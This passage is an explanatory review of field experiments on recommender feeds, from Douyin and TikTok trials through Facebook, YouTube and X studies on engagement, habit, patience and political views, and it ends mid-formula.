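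In *Impacts of Reducing Visibility of Friends' Liked Content on User Content Engagement*, Zhang, He and Zhang (2025) studied a newsfeed change that made friends' likes harder to see. People engaged with less content and a narrower range of it, mainly because they came across fewer of the niche items their friends liked. They also engaged less with content outside the social channels, so friends' likes seem to have encouraged people to explore the rest of the site.

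A mixture may work better than either source alone. In a model by Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, a share ρ of what each user sees comes from an algorithm's estimate of her interests, and the rest comes from the accounts she follows. Whatever she reposts updates the estimate and also reaches her followers. These are the results on an entropy scale from 0 to 1:

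| Algorithm's share of the feed (ρ) | Average diversity of what users repost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.36 |

When the algorithm selects a small share of what a user sees, it adds topics that are rare among the accounts she follows, but with a large share it mostly shows her more of what she has chosen before. Wang and Chang estimate that the algorithm's share on Twitter had reached about 0.5 by 2018. They place this within the range that increases diversity, although in the simulation above the benefit disappears at 0.35.

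Wang and Chang's Twitter data seem to show users' interests broadening, but this may only be because people retweeted more. They tracked 18,076 users who retweeted members of the US Congress, and the average entropy of the topics each user retweeted rose from 0.84 in 2014 to 1.31 in 2018. Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016. But the average user also went from 13 retweets a year to 43, and a small sample of retweets makes a user's interests look narrower than they are. By an approximation that Wang and Chang also use, n retweets spread over K topics understate entropy by about (K − 1)/2n. With their 21 topics, that shortfall drops from 0.77 to 0.23 as retweets rise from 13 to 43. The approximation is rough for so few retweets, but the drop of 0.54 is larger than the entire observed rise in entropy of 0.47.

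## Douyin and other short-video apps: experiments on the feed

Unlike the WeChat experiment, some studies of short-video apps kept following users after the treatment ended. Economists paid people to go without personalisation for four weeks, then followed them for about another month. One large Chinese platform tracked its users for eight weeks after a one-week campaign.

### Four weeks without personalisation on Douyin

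Yu Gao and Juanjuan Meng of Peking University ran the first Douyin trial with co-authors in 2022. Its entry in a public registry, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), lists three groups of 75 people, drawn from university students and the general population. From 31 May to 26 June, one group had to log out of their accounts, which stopped the personalisation. Another had to stop using Douyin, and a control group used it as usual. The researchers monitored the accounts, collected screen-time records from participants' phones, and gave participants surveys and tests.

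An early summary of the results, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, reports that people who had logged out used Douyin significantly less after the four weeks. They also rated their work or study as more efficient and thought worse of the app. People who had given up Douyin went back to using it about as much as before, and their mental health was worse. Neither group changed in cognitive ability or in how polarised their opinions were.

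The summary doesn't report effect sizes or how many people followed the instructions. The researchers also registered the trial four weeks after the treatment ended, so the registration can't show which outcomes they chose in advance.

The findings of no change are weak evidence because the groups were small. With 75 people in each, the standard error of a difference between two groups is √(2/75), or about 0.16 standard deviations. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.46 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier scores would lower that threshold somewhat. On an IQ scale, 0.46 standard deviations is about 7 points, and few people would expect a month without Douyin to change scores that much.

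The researchers later reported that switching off personalisation had improved "cognitive competence", which seems to contradict the early summary. The likely explanation is that their index of cognitive competence, described in the plan for their second trial (Gao, Gao and colleagues, *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*), combines test scores with people's ratings of their own efficiency. The index can therefore rise when people merely feel more productive. Participants also knew that they had logged out of Douyin, and some probably expected to get more done.

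### Habit and other reasons for using an app less

The fall in use after the trial suggests that part of people's earlier viewing was habit. A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a woman's daily viewing in any week, in minutes, is

viewing this week = 42 + 0.3 × viewing last week

Without any intervention, her viewing settles at 60 minutes, 18 of which come from having watched the week before. The table shows what happens if an experiment cuts her viewing to 20 minutes or to zero for some weeks and then lifts the limit.

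| | Before | During | 1 week after | 2 weeks after | 3 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No habit, cut to 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Habit, cut to 20 | 60 | 20 | 48 | 56 | 59 |
| Habit, cut to 0 | 60 | 0 | 42 | 55 | 58 |

If all of her viewing reflected a settled want, she would go straight back to 60 minutes. With a habit, she returns gradually.

In a 2020 experiment reported in *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) offered some American adults $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The offer lasted three weeks, and those who received it continued to use these services less after it ended.

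The model fits the people who logged out of Douyin, but not those who gave it up. Those who gave it up cut their viewing more, so the model predicts a larger drop in their viewing afterwards, which did not happen. One possible reason is that a habit weakens faster when it stops being rewarding than when it is interrupted. People who had logged out could still open Douyin, but they found a duller feed each time. Those who had given it up remembered only the personalised feed, and may have returned to it eagerly.

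The contrast may also be due to chance. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the two effects differ. With 75 people per group, the margin of error on each comparison with the control group is about 0.32 standard deviations. If use fell by 0.40 standard deviations in one group and 0.25 in the other, only the first fall would be significant, even though the difference between the two is well within the margin of error.

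The lasting fall could also have causes other than habit. People who logged out had learned what four weeks without a personalised feed were like, and their lower opinion of Douyin suggests that some changed their beliefs about it. Some may also have kept watching as guests without logging back in, which would show up in screen-time records but not in records of when their accounts were online. Douyin's recommendations may also have become worse after a month without fresh data. But this alone cannot explain why only the people who logged out cut back, because the accounts of people who gave up the app went without data for just as long.

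### The second Douyin trial

A larger trial could settle some of these questions. *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025) describes a planned sample of 750, again in three equal groups, with treatment from 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025 and follow-up until 2 February. With 250 people per group, the trial can reliably detect differences as small as 0.25 standard deviations, down from 0.46.

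Gao and colleagues recruited adults who had used Douyin in the previous 30 days. Participants followed the research team's Douyin account, which let a program check eight times a day whether they were online. They also uploaded their phone's screen-time summary every Sunday. The summary would show if someone who was supposed to have given up Douyin was watching as a guest, which the account check would miss. People in the two treatment groups earned 10 yuan (about $1.40) for each week they followed the rules, on top of payments for filling in surveys.

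Both kinds of monitoring continued for four weeks after the treatment, so the researchers can tell whether people watched less or only stayed logged out. They also planned to ask participants whether Douyin's recommendations had become less engaging after the first month, and whether they would be willing to turn personalisation off.

The team has not posted any results. The registry entry, last updated in January 2025, still lists the trial as ongoing, so it is unknown whether the larger sample confirms the lasting fall in use. The team has also planned a trial of whether telling users about Douyin's off switch leads them to use it. In *Managing Digital Addiction*, Chen (2025) has registered a trial of telling people how far they misjudge their own Douyin use.

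### TikTok without a personalised feed

Two experiments on TikTok support the finding that people use a short-video app less when its feed is less personal. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 users kept their normal feed for a week, then had a less personalised one for another week. In the second week, they opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They felt more in control of their use but enjoyed it less. The experiment compared each person's two weeks, so other differences between the weeks could have affected the result.

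Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, randomly assigned TikTok users in the European Union to keep personalisation or switch it off for two weeks. Switching it off reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or political polarisation. The analysis covers 612 people. A conference abstract published during the experiment, SIPS's *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), reports 700 participants, so about one in eight may have dropped out or failed the researchers' checks. If people who disliked the impersonal feed were more likely to leave, the results would make switching off look better than it is.

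Both experiments measured people's reactions to the altered feed itself, so neither is evidence of a lasting effect. The drop in enjoyment is a reason not to treat lower use as a gain in every case, since people gave up some viewing they liked.

### Use that people would rather avoid

Habitual use can still be wanted, as when someone watches cooking videos every evening and is glad of it. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), a study of TikTok users, stresses that harm from compulsive behaviour, not the amount of use, defines addiction. Viewing logs may not record that harm.

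Allcott and colleagues instead tested whether people would restrict their own use if they could. They gave a random group of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, and participants usually couldn't override those limits immediately. They were neither required nor paid to use the tool, but 89% of the group did. The group's use fell and stayed lower than the control group's, and people were willing to pay to keep the tool after the experiment. They also reported fewer problems such as losing sleep, using their phones mindlessly or staying on longer than intended.

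People's decisions to limit their viewing in advance are better evidence of unwanted use than click records. Few would have had a reason to set limits if their viewing had matched what they wanted on reflection. The tool they used did not change the apps or their recommendations.

By combining the experiment with an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. This excess use was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. These estimates depend on the model as well as on participants' behavior. They also cover all use of the services, including messages from friends and ordinary web browsing, so they do not show how much of the excess comes from recommendations.

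Evidence on well-being is less consistent. American participants who cut their use reported slightly better well-being, but participants who gave up Douyin in 2022 reported worse well-being. *Flick, Click, and Sick* used survey data from 2010 to 2022 to estimate the effect of short-video apps on mental health in China. It compared people whose local 4G coverage and earlier phone habits made them more or less likely to take up short video after Douyin's launch in September 2016. The estimated harm was 80% as large as the psychological effect of unemployment. However, good mobile coverage also brought games, shopping and constant messages from work, so the method may attribute some of their effects to short video.

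Years of using a short-video app could harm even people who feel worse when they stop for a month. Stopping immediately removes a source of company and entertainment, while any benefit to sleep or concentration may take longer to appear. In a meta-analysis of research on short videos and mental health, Tang (2026) called for more experiments and long-term studies because the existing evidence does not establish causes.

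### Patience as a measured preference

Gong, Li and Zhang (2025), a team from York University in Canada and two Chinese universities, have come closer to measuring a change in preference. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, they had some students turn off personalised recommendations in their short-video apps. They then measured patience by asking students to choose how much money to take early and how much to leave for later at a better rate.

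In their laboratory version, planned for about 300 students, people browsed short videos for a fixed time and then made these choices. The field version was planned to last four weeks and include about 200 students, a third of whom would not get personalised recommendations. The researchers report that turning off the recommendations made people more patient, but that the effect was confined to men. They attribute this to men's preference for highly stimulating videos. They give no effect sizes.

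Participants were all given the same choices outside the app, so differences in what the feed offered cannot explain the result. The trait measured also affects saving, study and health. If the result holds up, it is the most direct evidence from short-video apps that personalised feeds alter a preference.

These findings warrant caution for several reasons. A choice made just after watching videos may reflect a passing mood, and the researchers do not report whether the effect lasted once people turned personalisation back on. They registered the trial in May 2025, two years after it ended. The field version also had few participants for comparing men with women. If half of the 67 or so students without recommendations were men, the finding about men would rest partly on the choices of about 33 people.

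In a similar test in the second Douyin trial, Gao and colleagues asked participants how much of 10,000 yuan they would put off receiving for a year in return for a 10% bonus, first when the money was due today and then when it was due in a year. Suppose someone puts off 3,000 yuan in the first case and 7,000 in the second. The wait and the bonus are the same both times, so their impatience is mainly about having money now. Economists treat this pattern as a sign of weak self-control. The answers could show whether a month without personalisation affects people's patience in general or only their preference for immediate rewards.

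### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

All of these trials removed personalisation. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a much smaller change on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which they do not name. The platform has more than 400 million daily users, and a typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day on it.

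The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022 it promoted these videos to a random 10% of its users by adding a constant, b, to the ranking score:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

The extra points applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a reminder had appeared in the user's feed. Each person therefore got at most one boosted video, while a typical user sees roughly 400 videos a day on the app. The researchers compared 100,000 users in the treatment group with 100,000 in the control group, all active on the first day.

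| Time spent | Campaign week | Later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| In the app between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% through week 8 |
| In the app overall | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% in weeks 1–6, then no detectable effect |
| Watching live streams | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The campaign was meant to get people to go to bed, but it kept them up longer, and they were still watching more at night two months later. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign showed no effect, as one would expect if the reminders caused the increase.

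Only 18.5% of the treatment group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole effect came from the additional 16.2% who saw one, their total use rose by about 13.5%, or about 15 minutes a day for a typical user. The researchers estimate that these people's late-night use rose by 93%. That figure is probably too high, because its baseline is the average for all users, including the roughly one-third who never opened the app at night that week. If the affected people watched as much at night as other night users, the rise was closer to 60%, which is still a large effect for a video of less than 30 seconds.

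### Whether the recommender learned or users were persuaded

Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender new data about preferences that users already had. A recommender that wrongly predicts that a user dislikes celebrity videos will rarely show her any, so it collects little evidence that could correct the prediction. The boost put such a video in her feed, and her response provided that evidence. The recommender then showed her more of what she liked, and continued to do so after the boost ended.

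Another possibility is that the reminders persuaded the viewers. A friendly video from a famous actor could work as an advertisement for celebrity content, or make people fonder of the app. The researchers tried to separate the two explanations by splitting viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

If the recommender learned, it should change how many videos it recommends, especially in categories popular with fans of celebrity content. If the reminders worked as an advertisement for such content, people should also play a larger share of the related videos they are offered.

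The next table applies this to a few of the 38 categories. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the published averages.

| Category | Shown per day, control group | Change in number shown, weeks 1–8 | Change in number shown, campaign week | Change in number played, campaign week | Implied change in share played, campaign week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 17.5 | +6.8% | +7.3% | +10.0% | +2.5% |
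| Anime | 15.8 | +4.2% | +4.4% | +4.8% | +0.4% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 8.4 | +2.1% | +4.9% | +5.7% | +0.8% |
| Food | 20.5 | +0.3% | −0.3% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Cars | 10.1 | −2.5% | −1.5% | +1.8% | +3.4% |

The categories that celebrity fans had tended to see before the campaign gained the most in the feed, and this relationship was strong across all categories. People also played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, but these gains were not significantly related to celebrity content. For example, the share played rose more for cars than for celebrity videos, which an advertisement for celebrities would hardly explain. The researchers suggest that the recommender also became better at picking individual videos within each category.

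The live-stream result is evidence against the idea that people had simply come to like the app more, because live streams are part of the same app but outside the recommender that the campaign changed. Luo and colleagues say they cannot fully rule this idea out.

A change in viewing hours could also alter the mix of videos if the app shows more games at night, but this effect seems too small to explain the measured 3.9% rise in the share of games. If a tenth of all viewing happened at night and games were twice as common then, a lasting 5% rise in night viewing would raise the share of games in the whole feed by only 0.4%.

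Their other evidence for learning is weaker. They divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content they had previously seen. They expected the largest changes in the two groups that had seen a moderate amount, since the system would have had some evidence of those users' interest but not enough. The share of celebrity videos in the feed rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in these groups and changed by between −0.05% and 0.6% in the others, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

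The size of the effect is also hard to explain by learning. Each person got only one boosted video, which adds very little to a record of thousands of views. Anything the system learned from all viewers together would have affected the control group's feeds too, so it cannot explain the difference between the groups. One video could still have generated much more data if it led people to follow the celebrity or look at their other videos. But the effect was largest in the campaign week, when the system had the least time to learn, so some of it may have been a direct response to the reminders.

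The evidence therefore suggests that learning was the main reason the feed stayed different, but it does not show how much of the extra viewing learning caused. The experiment measured what people saw and did, but not their tastes outside the feed or whether they were glad of the extra viewing.

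## Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X: ranked feeds and political views

Political opinions are easier to measure outside an app than a taste for anime or cooking videos, because survey researchers have asked the same questions for decades. One question asks people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Political scientists call hostility towards the other party "affective polarisation", and it can change while views on policy stay the same. The 2022 Douyin trial detected no effect on how polarised opinions were, but it had only 75 people in each group. Experiments on American platforms have been much larger.

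### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The largest of these experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led it with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and they published the results in *Science* in 2023. More than 20,000 users of each platform took part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group saw a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranked feed.

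Switching to a chronological feed cut people's time on the platforms by about a fifth. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time a day than the average US monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological-feed group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

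What they saw on Facebook also changed:

| Content | Average share of the feed | Change with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% |

Despite this, Guess and colleagues detected no effect on affective polarisation, disagreement about issues, political knowledge or turnout. Two related experiments ran during the same months. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, and the other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither detectably changed polarisation, although removing reshared posts left people knowing less about the news.

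In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta presented the findings as showing no detectable impact on polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, thought the studies were rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

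### How large an effect the study could have missed

Cunningham (2023) points out that the study's estimated effects on affective polarisation were all below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. The average participant answered the questions after about a month and a half of treatment. Affective polarisation in the US grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 a year. The study could therefore have failed to detect an effect as large as the average yearly increase in the US.

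The experiment also changed each participant's feed but not those of their friends and family, and it lasted a few months on platforms that people had used for years. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6, which is more than half of the rise since 1978.

He still doubts that social media is the main cause. Polarisation had been growing for two decades before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online. Other countries adopted the same platforms without a similar rise. These national trends are more direct evidence than the experiment on whether social media is the main cause.

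Guess and colleagues suggested that three months may be too short to change opinions, which may be especially hard to shift during a presidential campaign. They also noted that the algorithm still influenced the chronological feed through posts by friends who had ranked feeds and reacted to what they saw there.

### Meta's emergency measures

After election day, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 of these "break-glass" changes during the experiment, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. Because the ranked feed was the control condition, for part of the experiment the researchers compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that was unusually strict about misinformation.

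Using data from Meta on more than a thousand news sources, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% in the period when the measures may have applied. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the measures cut such content in the ranked feed by 24% from 3 November onwards and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed would still have contained about 32% less without them. This is a rough estimate because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

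The emergency measures also affect how far the result on attitudes applies. If Facebook's normal ranking made people more hostile and the emergency version did not, the experiment would have missed much of the harm. Guess and colleagues stand by their results, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* (2024), and outsiders still know very little about what most of the measures did or when they applied. The researchers registered their plans in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows researchers are studying its feed could improve the feed just for the duration of the study.

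### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Researchers can avoid depending on a platform by building their own. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans on a website the researchers built to look like YouTube.

In the first three, each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage. People with liberal or conservative views on the issue got a video from their own side, and moderates got one from a side chosen at random. The site then offered four videos that the researchers had taken from YouTube's real recommendations. For some participants, two of the four agreed with the video they had just watched and two opposed it, while for the others, three agreed and one opposed it. People chose up to four further videos this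 way and spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. They answered questions about the issue a week before the session and again right after it.

The slanted recommendations led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often, but participants' opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only detectable changes were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05, both in the conservative direction. The experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. An average shift of 0.04 would result if about one person in six moved up one step on every five-point question.

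The difference between the two treatments was fairly small, though, since 12 percentage points over four choices is about half a video. The starting video itself had a larger effect on moderates when slanted recommendations followed it. So the videos could persuade people a little, but adding one more like-minded option to each menu did not change their viewing enough to matter much.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that YouTube leads people to more and more extreme videos. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued this in 2018 and suggested that YouTube might be one of the century's most powerful means of radicalising people. Liu and colleagues showed participants a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. Both kinds of sequence had the same effect on opinions. The researchers also found that YouTube's actual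 recommendations led from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones. They collected those recommendations after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so Tufekci may have been right about the earlier version.

These experiments tested only a single session, without recommendations based on each person's viewing history. The averages could also hide a strong effect on a few people. If 2% of viewers moved by 0.5 on the opinion scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.01, too little for these experiments to detect. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users harmed a minority of about that size.

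### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook study and the YouTube experiments seemed to suggest that ranking has little effect on political views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a different result in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, partly because they also tested what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed.

In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, without X's help. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The main analysis covers the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always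 or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76% of these people used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. This produced four groups:

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched to algorithm | Began with algorithm, stayed | Began with algorithm, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for sharing Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
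| Consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Have no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Use X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the score for Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. The score moves in steps of a third, so this is equivalent to one person in seven adopting one more of these priorities. An index of all the questions about policy and current news moved towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

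Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, well within the margin of error. Neither change detectably affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. Someone could worry more about immigration without becoming a Republican or disliking Democrats more.

Chance could explain the contrast between the two treatments in the 2022 Douyin trial, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between the effects of switching X's algorithm on and off. If switching it off reversed the effect of switching it on, the two effects would sum to about zero. The published figures imply a sum of 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05.

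### What the algorithm showed people

Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Gauthier and colleagues used a language model to classify the posts by political leaning and by type of account.

| Posts per 100 | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| Liberal | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| From political activists | 21.5 | 27.3 |
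| From news organisations | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4 | 51.6 |

Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The algorithm added about 2.5 conservative posts per 100, or nearly 190 over seven weeks for someone who sees 150 posts a day. It also removed more than half of the posts from news organisations, so the posts people stopped seeing may have contributed as much to the shift in opinion as the ones they saw instead. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, because the algorithm made both changes at once.

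The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as other users, but the change in views seems to have come from Republicans and independents. The sample was too small to test reliably whether the effect on views differed between these groups.

X could have caused this shift without intending to. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted whatever drew attention, which at that time and place was more often conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed had about five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. If he is right, a ranker aimed only at engagement could push opinion to the left in another country or year.

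### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to accounts that users discover through the algorithm and follow. Users still see these accounts after they switch to the chronological feed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman follows 100 accounts that post equally often, 10 of them run by political activists. The algorithm doubles activists' share of the posts she sees, and after some months she has followed 10 more activists.

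| Her feed | Activist posts |
|---|---|
| Chronological, before she tries the algorithm | 10% |
| Algorithmic | 20% |
| Chronological, afterwards (20 of 110 accounts) | 18% |

Switching the algorithm on raises the share of activist posts in the user's feed from 10% to 20%, while switching it off lowers the share only from 20% to 18%. An experiment that switches it off would therefore probably find no effect, even if activist posts strongly influenced her. A user persuaded by a post can also keep her new opinion after the post disappears.

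The same reasoning applies to the Facebook and Instagram study. It only tested switching the algorithm off, and its participants had mostly used ranked feeds for years. Its null result is good evidence that a chronological feed would not quickly make such people less hostile. It is much weaker evidence that the ranked feed had been harmless, because any lasting effect would already have been present in both groups. The study also does not show that there was such an effect.

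Some direct evidence supports this explanation. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people who had begun on the chronological feed were more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers also examined these people's chronological feeds, whether or not they were using them. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the group that had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off did not change the kinds of accounts they followed.

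The four groups in the table also fit the explanation. On all three political questions, the people who had just started using the algorithm and those who had just stopped both ended up close to those who had used it all along, while the group that stayed on the chronological feed throughout differed.

### Doubts about the explanation

The evidence on followed accounts comes from few people. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed, so the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% in the share following a conservative account amounts to about ten people. The comparison of chronological feeds uses an even smaller group, because only 599 participants in the whole study ran the extension at the end.

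The researchers infer that the algorithm's effects last by comparing different people, since nobody in the experiment had it switched on and then off again. The 24% who began on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more often white than typical users, and they used X more. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but no adjustment can rule out a difference in personality. People who make the effort to choose a chronological feed might also react more strongly to losing it.

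These people had presumably seen the algorithmic feed before, because it was the default and they had to choose to leave it. If a first exposure has lasting effects, they should already have shown some. One possible explanation is that X's algorithm had changed since they last used it, as Elon Musk had bought the company the previous autumn. Another is that they had left the algorithmic feed too soon to follow many new accounts.

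Switching the algorithm off also changed people's feeds more than the explanation suggests. They saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news organisations and fewer from liberal activists, but their views did not change. The overall shares of conservative and liberal posts did not change detectably.

Gauthier and colleagues find further support in experiments where people left Facebook, which removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. One such experiment in 2018 reported lower political polarisation. But Cunningham shows that this result depended heavily on a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. The experiment also found no significant change in people's feelings about the parties. In a larger experiment before the 2020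 election, leaving Facebook reduced reported votes for Donald Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold for statistical significance the researchers had set in advance.

The result also comes from one platform during one summer. X has since rebuilt its ranking around a transformer, so the 2026 feed may not have the same effect. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a deployed recommender changed what people think about matters outside the app. It is less clear whether the algorithm changed their preferences or only their beliefs, because someone who has read more about crime may give it priority without valuing safety any more than before.

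### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it lowered the share of uncivil posts by about 1.4 percentage points but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by about 1.8 points. A more precise experiment would change only the posts that researchers suspect of causing hostility.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reordered participants' feeds on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's algorithmic feed and sent it to a language model, which checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four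 of these features counted as hostile. The extension then reordered the feed before the participant saw it, delaying it by about three seconds.

For three days, the 1,256 people who completed the study saw their usual feed. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in the other. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants rated the opposing party on the feeling thermometer before the study and the day after it, and sometimes in short surveys within the feed.

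| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, within the feed (0–100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, within the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, within the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version that *Science* published in 2025, summarises this as a shift of two points, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of growth in American polarisation. That comparison is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the group with fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, equivalent to between a few months and nearly six years of growth. The changes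 in anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey the day after, and nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This study changed affective polarisation in a week, while seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not, but its treatment was much stronger. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of an average participant's feed, and pushing them down removed nearly 10 posts in every 100. The participants also had unusually political feeds. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argues that the study helps reconcile the mixed results of earlier experiments, because changing how much people see of each side often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect.

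Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares, but the study was too small to show whether a company would lose users by making its feed calmer. Participants who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, about twice the control group's 0.52%, but even this difference was not statistically significant. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than milder ones. A ranker that rewards engagement may therefore promote hostile posts mainly because they are political.

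### What people choose to post

All of these experiments changed what people read and then measured the effects on those same people. Ranking also affects the people who post. Clementson (2026) argues in a November commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, that ranking rewards some messages, teaches people what will spread, and so gradually changes what is available for anyone to see. The political scientist Kevin Munger thinks this feedback from audiences to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. In his account, producers are either hooked on the reactions they get or are media companies that watch their audience numbers to maximise profit.

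The incentive to adapt to X's algorithm was large. In the 2023 experiment, posts from news organisations made up a 58% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological feed, while the share from activists was 27% larger. An editor or campaigner who follows audience figures would soon notice such a difference, and some would change what they write.

A simple model shows how much experiments on individual readers could miss. Suppose that the change in a person's opinion is

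change = d × (1 if her own feed is ranked, otherwise 0) + s × (share of all users with ranked feeds)

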